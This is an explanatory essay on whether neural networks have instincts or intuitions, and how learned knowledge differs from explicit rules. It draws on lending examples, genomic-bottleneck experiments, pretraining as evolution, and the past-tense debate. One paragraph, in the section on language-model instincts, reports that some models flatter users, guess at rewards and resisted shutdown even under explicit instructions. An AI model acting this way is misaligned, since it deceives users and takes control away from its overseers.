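# Do neural networks have instincts? How learned knowledge differs from explicit rules, and whether it can be explained

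## What instinct, intuition and rule mean, and where a network keeps what it has learned

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Programmers specify how the units are arranged, but the network's knowledge of photographs or sentences comes from training, in which a program adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs match a large set of examples. A trained network can therefore give a right answer without containing any written reason for it, and people often describe it as having instinct or intuition. In the study of animals and people, instinct and intuition mean different things, and both differ from following a rule.

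A lender's decision on small loans is enough to show the contrast with rules. The lender could write down an instruction: refuse anyone who has missed a payment and earns under 35,000 a year. This is an explicit rule, an instruction in symbols that a person or a machine reads and applies, of the form "if A, then B". The lender could instead use a single artificial neuron, the smallest piece of a network, which computes

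z = 1.5 × income (in tens of thousands) − 2 × missed payments − 3

and approve the loan if z is above 0. An applicant who earns 30,000 and has missed one payment scores 4.5 − 2 − 3 = −0.5, so the lender refuses. The written rule leads to the same refusal, although the figure 35,000 appears nowhere in the neuron.

### How people use the words about AI

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2024) said in his *Banquet speech* as a Nobel laureate in physics that the new kind of AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". Eight months later, he told a conference in Las Vegas that AI companies should give their models "maternal instincts", so that machines cleverer than people would protect them as a mother protects a baby. Rogelberg (2025) reported the talk in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*. According to The Decoder's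 *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that developers should hard-code goals and guardrails, including plain orders such as "Don't run people over". LeCun wrote that these would be the machine's equivalent of instincts.

In that exchange, "instinct" first means a caring disposition that developers would somehow instil, and then a list of prohibitions. LeCun's usage partly matches the biological sense, since the machine would not have to learn its guardrails. But "Don't run people over" is an explicit rule written as a sentence, and animal instincts don't take that form.

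The word "intuition" fits language models, the networks that produce text, less well than it did a few years ago. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) compares these models to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, fast, associative thinking that does not check itself. It compares ordinary programs to System 2, which is slow and deliberate, and cautions that networks only behave "as if" they were intuitive. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) grants that most AI systems are strong at this kind of pattern matching, but points out that developers now use reward-based training to produce models that work through many steps before answering, without being prompted to. This is a fair correction for the answer as a whole, but each step still comes from the network's connections, not from a written rule, so the puzzle about unstated reasons now applies to each step.

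### Instinct

Naturalists defined instinct more narrowly. William Paley, an English theologian, called it a propensity "prior to experience and independent of instruction", and Alfred Russel Wallace, co-discoverer of natural selection with Darwin, described it as performing a complex act "without teaching or experience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) quotes both and traces how Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of the modern study of animal behaviour, tried to make the idea testable. In their early work, an innate behaviour was constant in form, typical of the species, able to develop in an animal raised alone, and complete in an animal that had had no chance to practise. Their main tool was the deprivation experiment. For example, researchers raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear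 its own species. If it sings the normal song the following spring, they count the song as innate.

Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*).

The psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953. A bird raised away from its species has still had food, light and the sound of its own voice, so the experiment rules out only the influences the experimenter withheld. Tinbergen came to agree that such a result shows only which part of the environment did not matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists have never settled on a definition of "innate" or "instinctive". But as *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic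 Information* observes, animals do act in fixed, species-typical ways, apparently without learning, and this behaviour still needs explaining.

A cautious definition of instinct is behaviour that an animal or system shows without having learned it in its own lifetime. This definition concerns where the behaviour came from, not how fast it is or whether anyone can state the reasons for it.

Most real abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Zador notes that young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, while the content of each map depends on where the rat has been. The lender's neuron has a similar division. Before any training, it is already set up to multiply each of its two inputs by a number, compute a sum and compare that sum with zero. Somebody also chose income and missed payments as inputs and left out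 the applicant's postcode. If the numbers 1.5, −2 and −3 came from training, they contain everything the neuron has learned about borrowers.

### Intuition and tacit knowledge

An intuition is a judgement, usually learned from experience, that comes without reasons the person making it can state. *Pathfinding*, a paper on the neural basis of intuition, cites a count of at least twenty definitions of the term and itself calls the feeling a "gut instinct". According to *Intuition and Insight*, however, the leading definitions all describe a process based on experience, with little awareness of its steps, that ends in a hunch. *Flow and intuition* separates intuitions from instinctual responses because intuitions need exposure to cues, and the habit takes time and practice to form. *Diagnosing intuition* argues that a doctor's fast response need not be "purely instinctive", because training,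 habit and language have shaped what the doctor sees.

Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who came to the subject from opposing schools, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that we should judge whether to trust an intuition by whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. A loan officer who sees for twenty years which borrowers repay has that chance. But the officer never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid, and a network trained on the same files lacks that information too.

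On this definition, "machine intuition" is a reasonable name for some systems. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, use it for a model that, given a description of a situation and a list of possible answers, returns a probability for each answer without generating an explanation. This ability is learned rather than instinctive, and they improved it with the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein had in mind. After a stage of training on the outcomes of actions in simulated environments, the model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from those environments rose from 50.6% to 64.8%.

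Intuition rests on what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which guides behaviour but which its holder cannot put into words. Polanyi (1962) began with the bicycle in *Tacit Knowing*, and later summarised the general point as "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist knows how to keep balance but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how it works. Recognising a face is similar. A witness might pick out a man at a glance, but when British police used a file of 550 facial features to build a likeness from the witness's memory, the picture served only as one clue among others. In one experiment, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People soon expected the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when asked.

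Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell allows for others to describe part of a skill. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts involved, but the performer had the skill before the study and could not describe it. Polanyi added that such studies are always incomplete, and that a learner who has practised the fragments must still find the knack of combining them. Any piece of tacit knowledge could therefore be tacit in one of two senses, which the philosopher Céline Budding distinguishes for networks in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). It may be tacit only in the sense that finding it takes tools and interpretive work. Or it may be tacit in the stronger sense that the structures guiding the behaviour have no description in meaningful terms, even in principle. Which sense applies has to be tested case by case.

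### Following a rule and fitting one

The written rule and the neuron both lead the lender to refuse the applicant with 30,000 and one missed payment, but this doesn't show that the neuron follows the rule. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it truly. A rule guides behaviour only if it is a cause of it, which for Quine meant that the person knows the rule and can state it. Falling bodies, for example, fit the law of falling bodies but are not guided by it. Quine also imagined Danish boys in two schools who learn English from two different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit every boy, but each grammar guides only the half who learned it. Neither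 guides a native speaker. Jaakko Hintikka, writing on Wittgenstein, describes a similarly concrete requirement, that a physical expression of the rule must play a part in real rule-following.

In the lender's case, we need only a few more applicants to tell the two apart. Suppose the lender approves everyone the written rule does not exclude.

| Applicant | Written rule | Neuron's score (z) | Neuron |
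|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 30,000, one missed payment | Refuse | −0.5 | Refuse |
| Earns 34,000, one missed payment | Refuse | 0.1 | Approve |
| Earns 40,000, two missed payments | Approve | −1.0 | Refuse |
| Earns 15,000, no missed payments | Approve | −0.75 | Refuse |

Doubling all three of the neuron's numbers, to 3, −4 and −6, leaves every decision the same, so testing more applicants could not reveal which set the lender uses. Budding makes the point with a network that sorts cats from dogs. The rule that pointy ears mean cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat might fit its decisions equally well. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule fits, but that rule would still only describe what the network does, without identifying anything inside it that produces the result.

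A computer that runs the neuron does follow instructions to multiply, add and compare. Those instructions are the same whether the network is used to assess loans or label photographs, and the lending policy is in the numbers, not the instructions. An expert system, which is a program that applies a stored list of if-then statements, would have the policy in those statements, where a programmer could read it.

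Many philosophers and linguists have wanted a category between merely fitting a rule and being guided by one. Noam Chomsky held that speakers have particular rules of grammar implicitly in mind, though they cannot state them. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what observation would show that a speaker has one grammar and not another that allows the same sentences. The question returned in the 1980s, when researchers disputed whether networks that learned English word endings had learned rules. Budding argues that language models can have this middle kind of knowledge, in the form of rules that nobody wrote down but that describe structures inside the network which cause its behaviour. This is disputed, and some philosophers would not call such a state knowledge at all. However, Quine's demand is easier to meet for a network than for a person, because researchers can look inside the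 network, change a part and observe what happens.

### Where the knowledge is

Engineers call the numbers 1.5 and −2 weights. A weight sets how strongly one unit, or one input, affects another. Training finds the weights by correcting errors. Suppose a past borrower in the lender's files had the same figures, 30,000 and one missed payment, and repaid in full. A standard formula turns the neuron's score of −0.5 into a 38% probability of repayment. The right answer was 100%, so the error is 0.62. The training program moves each number a small step in the direction that shrinks the error. In this example, the step is 0.1 × 0.62 × the input that the number multiplies. The income weight rises from 1.5 to 1.69, the weight on missed payments goes from −2 to −1.94, and the constant goes from −3 to −2.94. The same borrower now scores 0.18, enough for approval. The new numbers apply to all other borrowers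 too, so anyone with one missed payment now needs an income of about 28,900 instead of about 33,300. After many thousands of such steps on different files, the weights settle at values that give few errors over the whole set, without anyone having written down how much a missed payment should count.

Psychologists define learning as a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. In network research, as Zador explains, it means extracting statistical regularities from data and encoding them in the network's numbers. The examples can be loan files with known outcomes, but they can also be ordinary text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, the network learns to predict text, and the right answers come from the text itself. A network may also learn a different regularity from the one people wanted. Budding describes an image network that labelled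 horses correctly because the horse pictures in its training set carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test scores did not reveal its reliance on the watermark.

Training does not by itself make a network hard to read. The single neuron is still easy to read after training, and what it learned could be printed as a table. Each missed payment subtracts 2 points, which an extra 13,333 of income offsets, and an applicant with no missed payments needs an income above 20,000.

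In a typical network with several layers, the neuron's score goes to further units instead of to the lender, usually after a step that replaces any negative value with zero. For the applicant on 30,000 with one missed payment, the score of −0.5 becomes 0, and a raise of 1,000 leaves it at 0. For someone on 40,000 with one missed payment, the score is 1, and the same raise lifts it to 1.15. The income weight is 1.5 for both people, but the raise changes this unit's output only for the second, so the weight alone no longer shows how much income matters. Moreover, the units in the next layer receive unnamed outputs from earlier units instead of income and missed payments, and the same output may raise one unit's score and lower another's.

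Zador calculates that a network of N neurons, each connected to itself and every other, has N + N² adjustable numbers, or 1,001,000 for a thousand neurons. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, and the leading models have millions, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). People who have a model's file can look up any weight in it. But the weights do not correspond one to one with rules, because each piece of knowledge depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many pieces of knowledge.

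Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, therefore look for larger units of meaning. They start from activations, the values that units take while the network processes one input, like the −0.5 for one applicant. The weights, by contrast, stay the same for all inputs. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something recognisable, such as "Texas" or, in a large lending network, "income has recently fallen". A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out one step of a computation, such as combining a fall in income with a missed payment into a lower score. To test an account of what a feature or circuit does, researchers use an intervention, which means they deliberately change an activation and see whether the output changes as the account predicts. If they suppress the supposed "income has fallen" feature and the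 score does not change, the account was wrong, at least for that applicant.

Researchers can also alter what a network has stored. Budding reports that Meng and colleagues located a language model's association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris and changed it to Berlin. The model's answers to related questions then changed too, and it described walkers passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. Changing a stock phrase about Paris would not have had this effect. The edit had altered something that several different answers depended on, though Budding calls the evidence for such knowledge preliminary.

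### Three questions to ask of a network

The first question about any impressive behaviour is whether the knowledge behind it is innate or learned. For a network, this means asking what it could do before training and what its designers had already built into its structure.

The next question is whether people can write the knowledge as rules. For the lender's neuron, they can write an exact rule in one line. For a larger network, they might find an exact rule, a heuristic (a simple shortcut that is right in many cases but not guaranteed in all), or only a description too long for anyone to use. A rule that only fits the network's outputs is easier to find than one that describes what causes them.

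The last question is whether anyone can tell the applicant the reason for the decision. The applicant with an income of 30,000 can be told that the score was half a point short, and that an income of 33,400 or a record with no missed payment would have been enough. That explanation is complete, and it is also faithful, which means it names what produced the output. A lender whose model has a million weights could disclose all of them without helping the applicant understand the decision. It could also give a short, plausible explanation about the missed payment, but that would be false if something else had put the score below the threshold.

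## A network that works before it is trained: instinct in the strict sense

A team at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York built a neural network that read handwritten digits with 94% accuracy before it had any training of its own. This ability can reasonably be called an instinct, because the network did not learn it in its own lifetime. The team wanted to explain how an animal's genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections, can still produce a brain that works at birth.

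### How much a genome can hold

One member of the team, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, had argued five years earlier that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning. He began with how quickly young animals become capable. A colt walks within hours, a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they are born. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them. By contrast, one network that answered questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, without sleeping, would take almost four months to collect as many.

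Natural selection also favours an early start. Suppose two species perform equally well as adults, but one is at 98% of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. The first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is useful where the world changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

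A very small animal's genome has room for a complete wiring list. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so there are about 91,000 possible connections, and marking each as present or absent takes one bit. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, since 2^37 is roughly 10^11, so listing all 10^14 connections takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) count only the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and use rounder figures of about 10^9 bits for the genome and at least 10^15 for the connections. On either estimate, the list is at least hundreds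 of thousands of times too long to fit in the genome.

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He argues that experience need not supply everything the genome has no room for, because the genome holds rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. The short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, wires a grid of any size, but that grid has no particular skill. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that simple rules of this kind can account for the repeated modules of the retina, but not for a spider's web or a rat's inborn fear of the smell of a fox. The argument therefore needs evidence that a short description can specify a network with a particular skill.

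### Five hundred generations of digit readers

Shuvaev and colleagues used two kinds of network. The larger one stands for the brain. It takes a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, passes it through 800 intermediate units and ends in ten outputs, one for each digit, and it has 636,010 adjustable numbers. The smaller one stands for the genome and has 1,973 numbers, about 322 times fewer. (Strictly, it is a set of three tiny networks, one for each layer of connections and one for the intermediate units' constants.)

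The small network works by computing weights from addresses. Every unit in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. For a pixel, five of them give the column and five the row. Given the labels of a pixel and an intermediate unit, the small network outputs a single number, which becomes the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of labels produces the whole large network. To find a small network that does this well, the researchers repeated a cycle:

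1. The large network starts with random weights and trains on 10,000 labelled digits, a sixth of the training set.
2. The small network trains on a sample of the resulting weights. For each pair of labels, it learns to output the weight that training gave to that connection.
3. The small network generates all the large network's weights afresh. The copy is imperfect, because 1,973 numbers cannot store 636,010.
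4. The large network starts again from the generated weights, trains on another 10,000 digits, and the cycle continues for 500 rounds.

The repetition matters because many sets of weights read digits well, but most of them have no short description. Fitting the small network moves the weights towards patterns it can reproduce, and training moves them back towards patterns that read digits. After enough rounds, the small network can reproduce weights that read digits well. The researchers then generated the large network one last time and tested it, without further training, on digits they had kept out of the process.

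| Numbers in the small network | Compression | Accuracy before training |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 10% |
| 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% |
| 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% |
| 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% |

With ten digits to choose from, 10% is what guessing would give. The same large network reaches about 98% after ordinary training.

The small network's ability to read digits depended on which connection had which weight, not just on the weights being in a good range. To test this, the researchers shuffled the generated weights, so that the network had the same numbers in the wrong places. Accuracy fell to 10%. The shuffled network then learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so the range of values was still useful for learning.

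Only the last large network was untrained. Its predecessors had trained on 500 batches of 10,000 digits, or five million examples counting repeats, and the small network carried a compressed result of that training forward. This fits the definition of instinct, since a spider's ancestors also had long experience with flies. But a spider's own learning doesn't rewrite its genes, whereas in the experiment each generation's training directly changes the "genome". Shuvaev and colleagues concede that this is biologically unrealistic and resembles Lamarck's theory, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired. They argue that ordinary selection can produce a similar result. If animals that learn some behaviour quickly survive more often, the behaviour can become inborn over many generations, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

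The small network is a wiring rule in that it computes each connection from the addresses of its two ends. But it is itself a network with almost 2,000 learned numbers, so nobody can read it the way they read "connect to your four nearest neighbours". The digit reader's instinct is therefore compact but not explicit. The compression also changed what the large network responds to. In an ordinary trained network, the intermediate units' weights, laid out as pictures, looked like filters for individual digits, while in the generated network they looked more like detectors of edges and stripes, similar to those that scientists find in animals' visual systems.

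### What the inherited wiring is good for

When Shuvaev and colleagues trained the network generated for digits to sort pictures of clothing, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The clothing pictures had the same format and also fell into ten categories. The researchers had expected the network's detectors to help, since general detectors should be useful for other pictures. They attribute the result to the simplicity of the two tasks, which a network can solve without learning anything general about images.

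Their next experiment supports this explanation. It used a deeper network, with nine layers, and colour photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats and aeroplanes. At 92-fold compression, the generated network scored 76% before training, compared with 10% for random weights and 89% after full training. The researchers then trained it on photographs of house numbers. It needed about one pass through the photographs to learn them, while a network that started with random weights needed about 20. Copying all the weights from a network trained on the first set of photographs worked equally well, but required passing on 92 times as many values.

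The benefit came from the early layers. When the researchers passed on only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the directly copied version after 4.8. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from nothing, much as with the clothing.

Compression also changed how a simulated animal moved. The task rewards a two-legged "cheetah" for running forwards, and networks that start from random weights often learn odd solutions, such as sliding on the animal's back. The networks generated after compression ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, these networks did badly at first but recovered after several hundred attempts. Uncompressed networks took much longer because they had to unlearn movements that no longer worked. This is good evidence that a bottleneck can filter out solutions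 that depend on the particulars of one environment, though the compression was only about fivefold.

Networks that start well do not necessarily learn quickly. On the photographs, the generated network began far ahead, but from there it improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same score. By contrast, Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, report that simulated selection on starting weights produced networks that could not do the task at first but learned it faster. The journal's editors called the evidence useful but incomplete, and one reviewer objected that the method amounts to extra training plus copying the best parent's weights.

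In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) divided the work between inheritance and learning. Their network is a chain of identical modules that has to remember a stream of 0s and 1s, for example to report whether the last 40 digits contained an odd number of 1s. A small network generates the connections between modules, and ordinary training sets the output connections. This method required training far fewer numbers than learning every connection directly. In networks with small modules, the generated connections were also more robust to added random noise.

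These results do not reach the scale of a brain. The greatest compression that left performance almost intact was about 3,500-fold, on a video game, while the human genome would need closer to a million-fold. The method could in principle go further, because the labels lengthen slowly as the number of neurons grows. Ten billion neurons need labels of only 34 binary digits each, so the small network would need few extra inputs. But this sets only a lower limit on the size of the genome, and does not show how much skill a genome that small could pass on.

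### Does a language model have instincts?

The digit reader has a clear moment of birth, when the small network generates it, but a language model such as ChatGPT does not. Its weights start random, pretraining on text adjusts them for weeks or months, further training follows, and then millions of people use the model. Whether it has instincts depends on which of these stages we count as its lifetime.

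In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) compared pretraining to what evolution gives an animal before birth. His example was a zebra, which runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes of being born. It would get nowhere if it had to learn to run by twitching its muscles at random, so its brain must start with something powerful that evolution supplied. A network with billions of weights also needs a good starting point. Nobody is going to re-run evolution to provide one, but the network can get one by imitating the vast number of documents on the internet. In Karpathy's words, "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." He still called language models "ghosts" rather than animals, because they come from copying human documents.

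In an interview from the same month, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through a small amount of DNA, from which a brain must grow, whereas a model's weights already are the brain. Evolution therefore seems to supply a way to acquire knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy conceded much of this, but replied that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general machinery for picking up patterns and solving problems. He would like to keep this machinery, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove many of the facts, because models may rely on them too much.

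The digit experiment counts against the claim that evolution can't transmit knowledge, since the ability to read digits passed through the bottleneck without speeding up learning on the photographs. A rat's fear of fox odour is knowledge in the same sense. But Patel is right about the size of the channel. By Patel's estimate, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights keeps about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Even with such severe compression, the total is about 10^12 bits, more than a hundred times what the human genome can hold. Zador notes that engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually hand over all or most of its weights, so nothing forces the network to keep only what is general.

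Other writers have gone further than Karpathy. Zador suggested in 2019 that training on labelled examples could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately as "supervised learning". The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe the training of language models as greatly accelerated evolution. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman likens gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting weights in small steps, to evolution. He compares what a person learns in a lifetime to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text it is given while its weights stay fixed. Buckman notes that the comparison is weakened by how much a model can already do at the start of a conversation, which is far more than a newborn baby can.

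The two ways of counting give different answers for the same abilities:

| What the model has or does | If pretraining is its lifetime | If pretraining is its ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangement of its units, which designers chose | Innate | Innate |
| Writes grammatical English | Learned | Innate |
| Names the capital of France | Learned | Innate |
| Uses a word that the user has just invented and defined | Learned | Learned |

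Counting pretraining as ancestry fits the fact that the weights usually stay fixed while people use a model, so every conversation begins from the same inherited state. But it also makes knowing the capital of France an instinct, which stretches the meaning of the word. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a stronger reason to doubt the comparison. Evolution takes one small step per generation, and the learners in each generation start from scratch, learn for a lifetime and are then discarded. Pretraining keeps adjusting a single set of weights, and people then use those same weights. In this respect it is more like one long education, which would make a language model's fluency a learned intuition.

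This leaves the arrangement of the units as the model's only inheritance. Many participants in the debate about how children learn language treat that arrangement as neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, the central idea is that models have no knowledge of language or bias towards it before training. If they learn grammar anyway, perhaps children don't need an inborn grammar either. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) disputes the premise that the models start without bias. Developers have tried a vast number of designs and kept the ones that did well on language tests, so a kind of selection has already fitted today's designs to language. A fair test would draw designs at random from those with no bias towards language and train them on what a child hears.

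Selection of this sort might also give models something like drives. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy contrasts animals, which natural selection gave fear and a drive for self-preservation, with language models, which developers train to complete tasks and select partly by how users respond. He expects the results to include flattery and an "innate urge" to guess what a task rewards. That urge comes from training, so it is innate only if training counts as ancestry. Press reports sometimes say models have a "survival instinct" because some have resisted shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced the resistance it studied to unclear instructions, but Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models still resisted when the instructions were explicit.

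### A model that has never seen a real language

A baby is born knowing no language but ready to acquire any human one. Statisticians call this kind of readiness a prior, meaning a set of expectations that exists before any data arrive. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, tried to give a model such a prior by pretraining it entirely on artificial languages.

Each of these "languages" is a small random machine with 8 to 32 units. At each step, units update their values from one another using randomly chosen formulas and a little noise. The first eight units then each output a 0 or a 1, which together make one byte, the unit computers use to store text. Some units change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which links bytes that are far apart, as in real writing. The model trained on 150 billion of these bytes, and no language appeared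 twice, so memorising one did not help. The model could improve only by working out, from the start of each sequence, what sort of machine was producing it.

The ideal way to do this is to weight every possible language by how well it explains the bytes so far. Suppose there were only two languages, equally likely at first, and the first explains the sequence nine times better. The first gets a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the first gives the letter "e" a 50% chance of coming next and the second gives it 10%, the combined prediction is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. Training pushes the model towards predictions like these, although the model doesn't list the languages or do the sum explicitly.

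The researchers then fixed the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. At first it needed eight bits per byte, which means it was guessing evenly among all 256 possible values. One bit per byte would be the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely values. After a million bytes of a language, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

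This is closer to an inborn ability than anything in an ordinary language model, because the model sees no English during the stage that stands for evolution, and its weights don't change during the stage that stands for childhood. The model can also learn from examples in its input to compare numbers. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. People are also worse at comparing numbers that are close together.

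The prior, however, prepares the model for many kinds of structured sequences, not specifically for language. PPMd, a standard program for compressing files, also improves its predictions as it reads. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich found that their model beat it on source code (1.54 bits per byte against 1.82), bacterial DNA (1.94 against 2.09) and recorded speech (4.18 against 4.90). The model's preparation also depended partly on real language, because the researchers chose the settings of their random machines by how well the resulting models did on natural text. Even after reading a million bytes of English, about 200,000 words, the model predicts much less well than models trained on trillions of bytes.

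Other researchers use artificial data as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining, a stage they call pre-pretraining. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used grids of cells that change according to their neighbours' states. This warm-up made later language learning faster and more accurate, and worked better than a warm-up on web text. Earlier studies had used artificial languages of nested brackets, and some researchers took the gains as a sign that brackets predispose a network to learn grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) rejects that explanation, although it finds that the benefit persists in larger models.

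Inherited structure should matter most when training data is scarce. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, gave a language model a wiring pattern from a simulated evolutionary stage, then trained it on 100 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a person encounters while growing up. It did as well as or better than two closely matched models without the inherited wiring. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that training on artificial data first can also instil useful biases, and that the benefit shrinks as the amount of real text grows. But when real text was scarcest, at 100 million tokens, training on the same real text several times worked better than starting with any of the artificial data it tested.

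## English word endings: learned as rules or by analogy

Whatever language abilities children are born with, they have to learn the past tense of "walk" from experience. English-speaking children first use the correct past tense of a few common verbs, such as "came" and "went". Later they begin to say "comed" or "camed", and they take several years to return fully to the correct forms. If an adult shows them an invented action called "ricking", they tend to say that yesterday the man "ricked". Nobody taught them "ricked" or "comed", so many linguists concluded that children acquire the rule "add -ed" and apply it without being able to state it.

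The psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), showed that a network could behave in much the same way without containing such a rule. They compared the network to a honeycomb. A rule describes the honeycomb's regular shape, but the wax contains no statement of it. The shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, so in Quine's terms the rule fits the honeycomb but doesn't guide it.

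### A past tense without "add -ed"

The network takes the sound of a verb as input and outputs the sound of its past tense. It has 460 input units and 460 output units, with a weight between every input and every output, for a total of 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. Each unit stands for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, rather than for a word or a letter. One unit, for example, stands for a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. The middle of "came" switches on that unit and 15 others. Many other verbs switch on some of the same units, so what the network learns about one verb affects its response to the others.

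Each output unit adds up the weights from the active inputs. The further the sum is above the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit is to switch on. In training, a program compares the result with the correct past tense. If a unit stayed off when it should have switched on, the program raises the weight from each active input by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit switched on wrongly, the program does the reverse.

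To show why this procedure leads to errors like "comed", Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs. Every input pattern has three active units: one from units 1 to 3, one from units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and changes 7 to 8 or 8 to 7, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One exception, 1-4-7, stays the same and represents an irregular verb.

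1. The network first trains on only two patterns, 2-5-8 and the exception, 20 times each. It then gets each output unit right about 90% of the time. With one example of each kind, nothing marks either of them as regular.
2. Training continues on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of which swap 7 and 8. After ten rounds, the weights favour swapping so strongly that the network swaps the exception too, although it had handled it well before.
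3. After 40 rounds, it still gets the exception wrong more than half the time. Only when errors on the regular patterns have become rare do the weights adjust to the exception, and after 500 rounds the network gets nearly everything right.

The full network went through the same stages. It first learned ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and did well on them. After ten rounds, the researchers added 410 more verbs, about four-fifths of them regular. For about the next 20 rounds, wrong forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones, but by round 200 the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Its performance on irregular verbs dipped sharply in large part because so many regular verbs were added at once. Rumelhart and McClelland admit that their schedule exaggerates the change, although children's vocabularies also go through a period of very fast growth.

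The researchers then tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training, 72 of them regular. For 60 of the regular verbs, the correct past tense was among its strong candidates. It also produced the right version of the ending, which sounds like "t" in "walked" and "d" in "jogged" and adds a syllable in "sweated". For "cling", it produced the irregular "clung" as well as "clinged". But it had no strong answer for "jump" or "pump", put two endings on "type", and gave "membled" as one past tense of "mail". Children make mistakes too, and in the experiment that introduced "ricked", they gave the regular form of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Still, a speaker who had the rule "add -ed" would handle "jump" as easily as any other verb, which the network failed to do.

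### The case for keeping rules

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince took the network seriously as a theory of what children know. They praised its precision but rejected the theory, arguing that the network fails even at the past tense and that the facts about English and about children are good evidence for rules.

Several of their objections concern what the network can represent. It treats a word as an unordered collection of sound triples, so it cannot represent certain words. Its input also contains only sound, so it has to give the same past tense to "ring" a bell and "ring" a city with troops, though English has "rang" for the first and "ringed" for the second.

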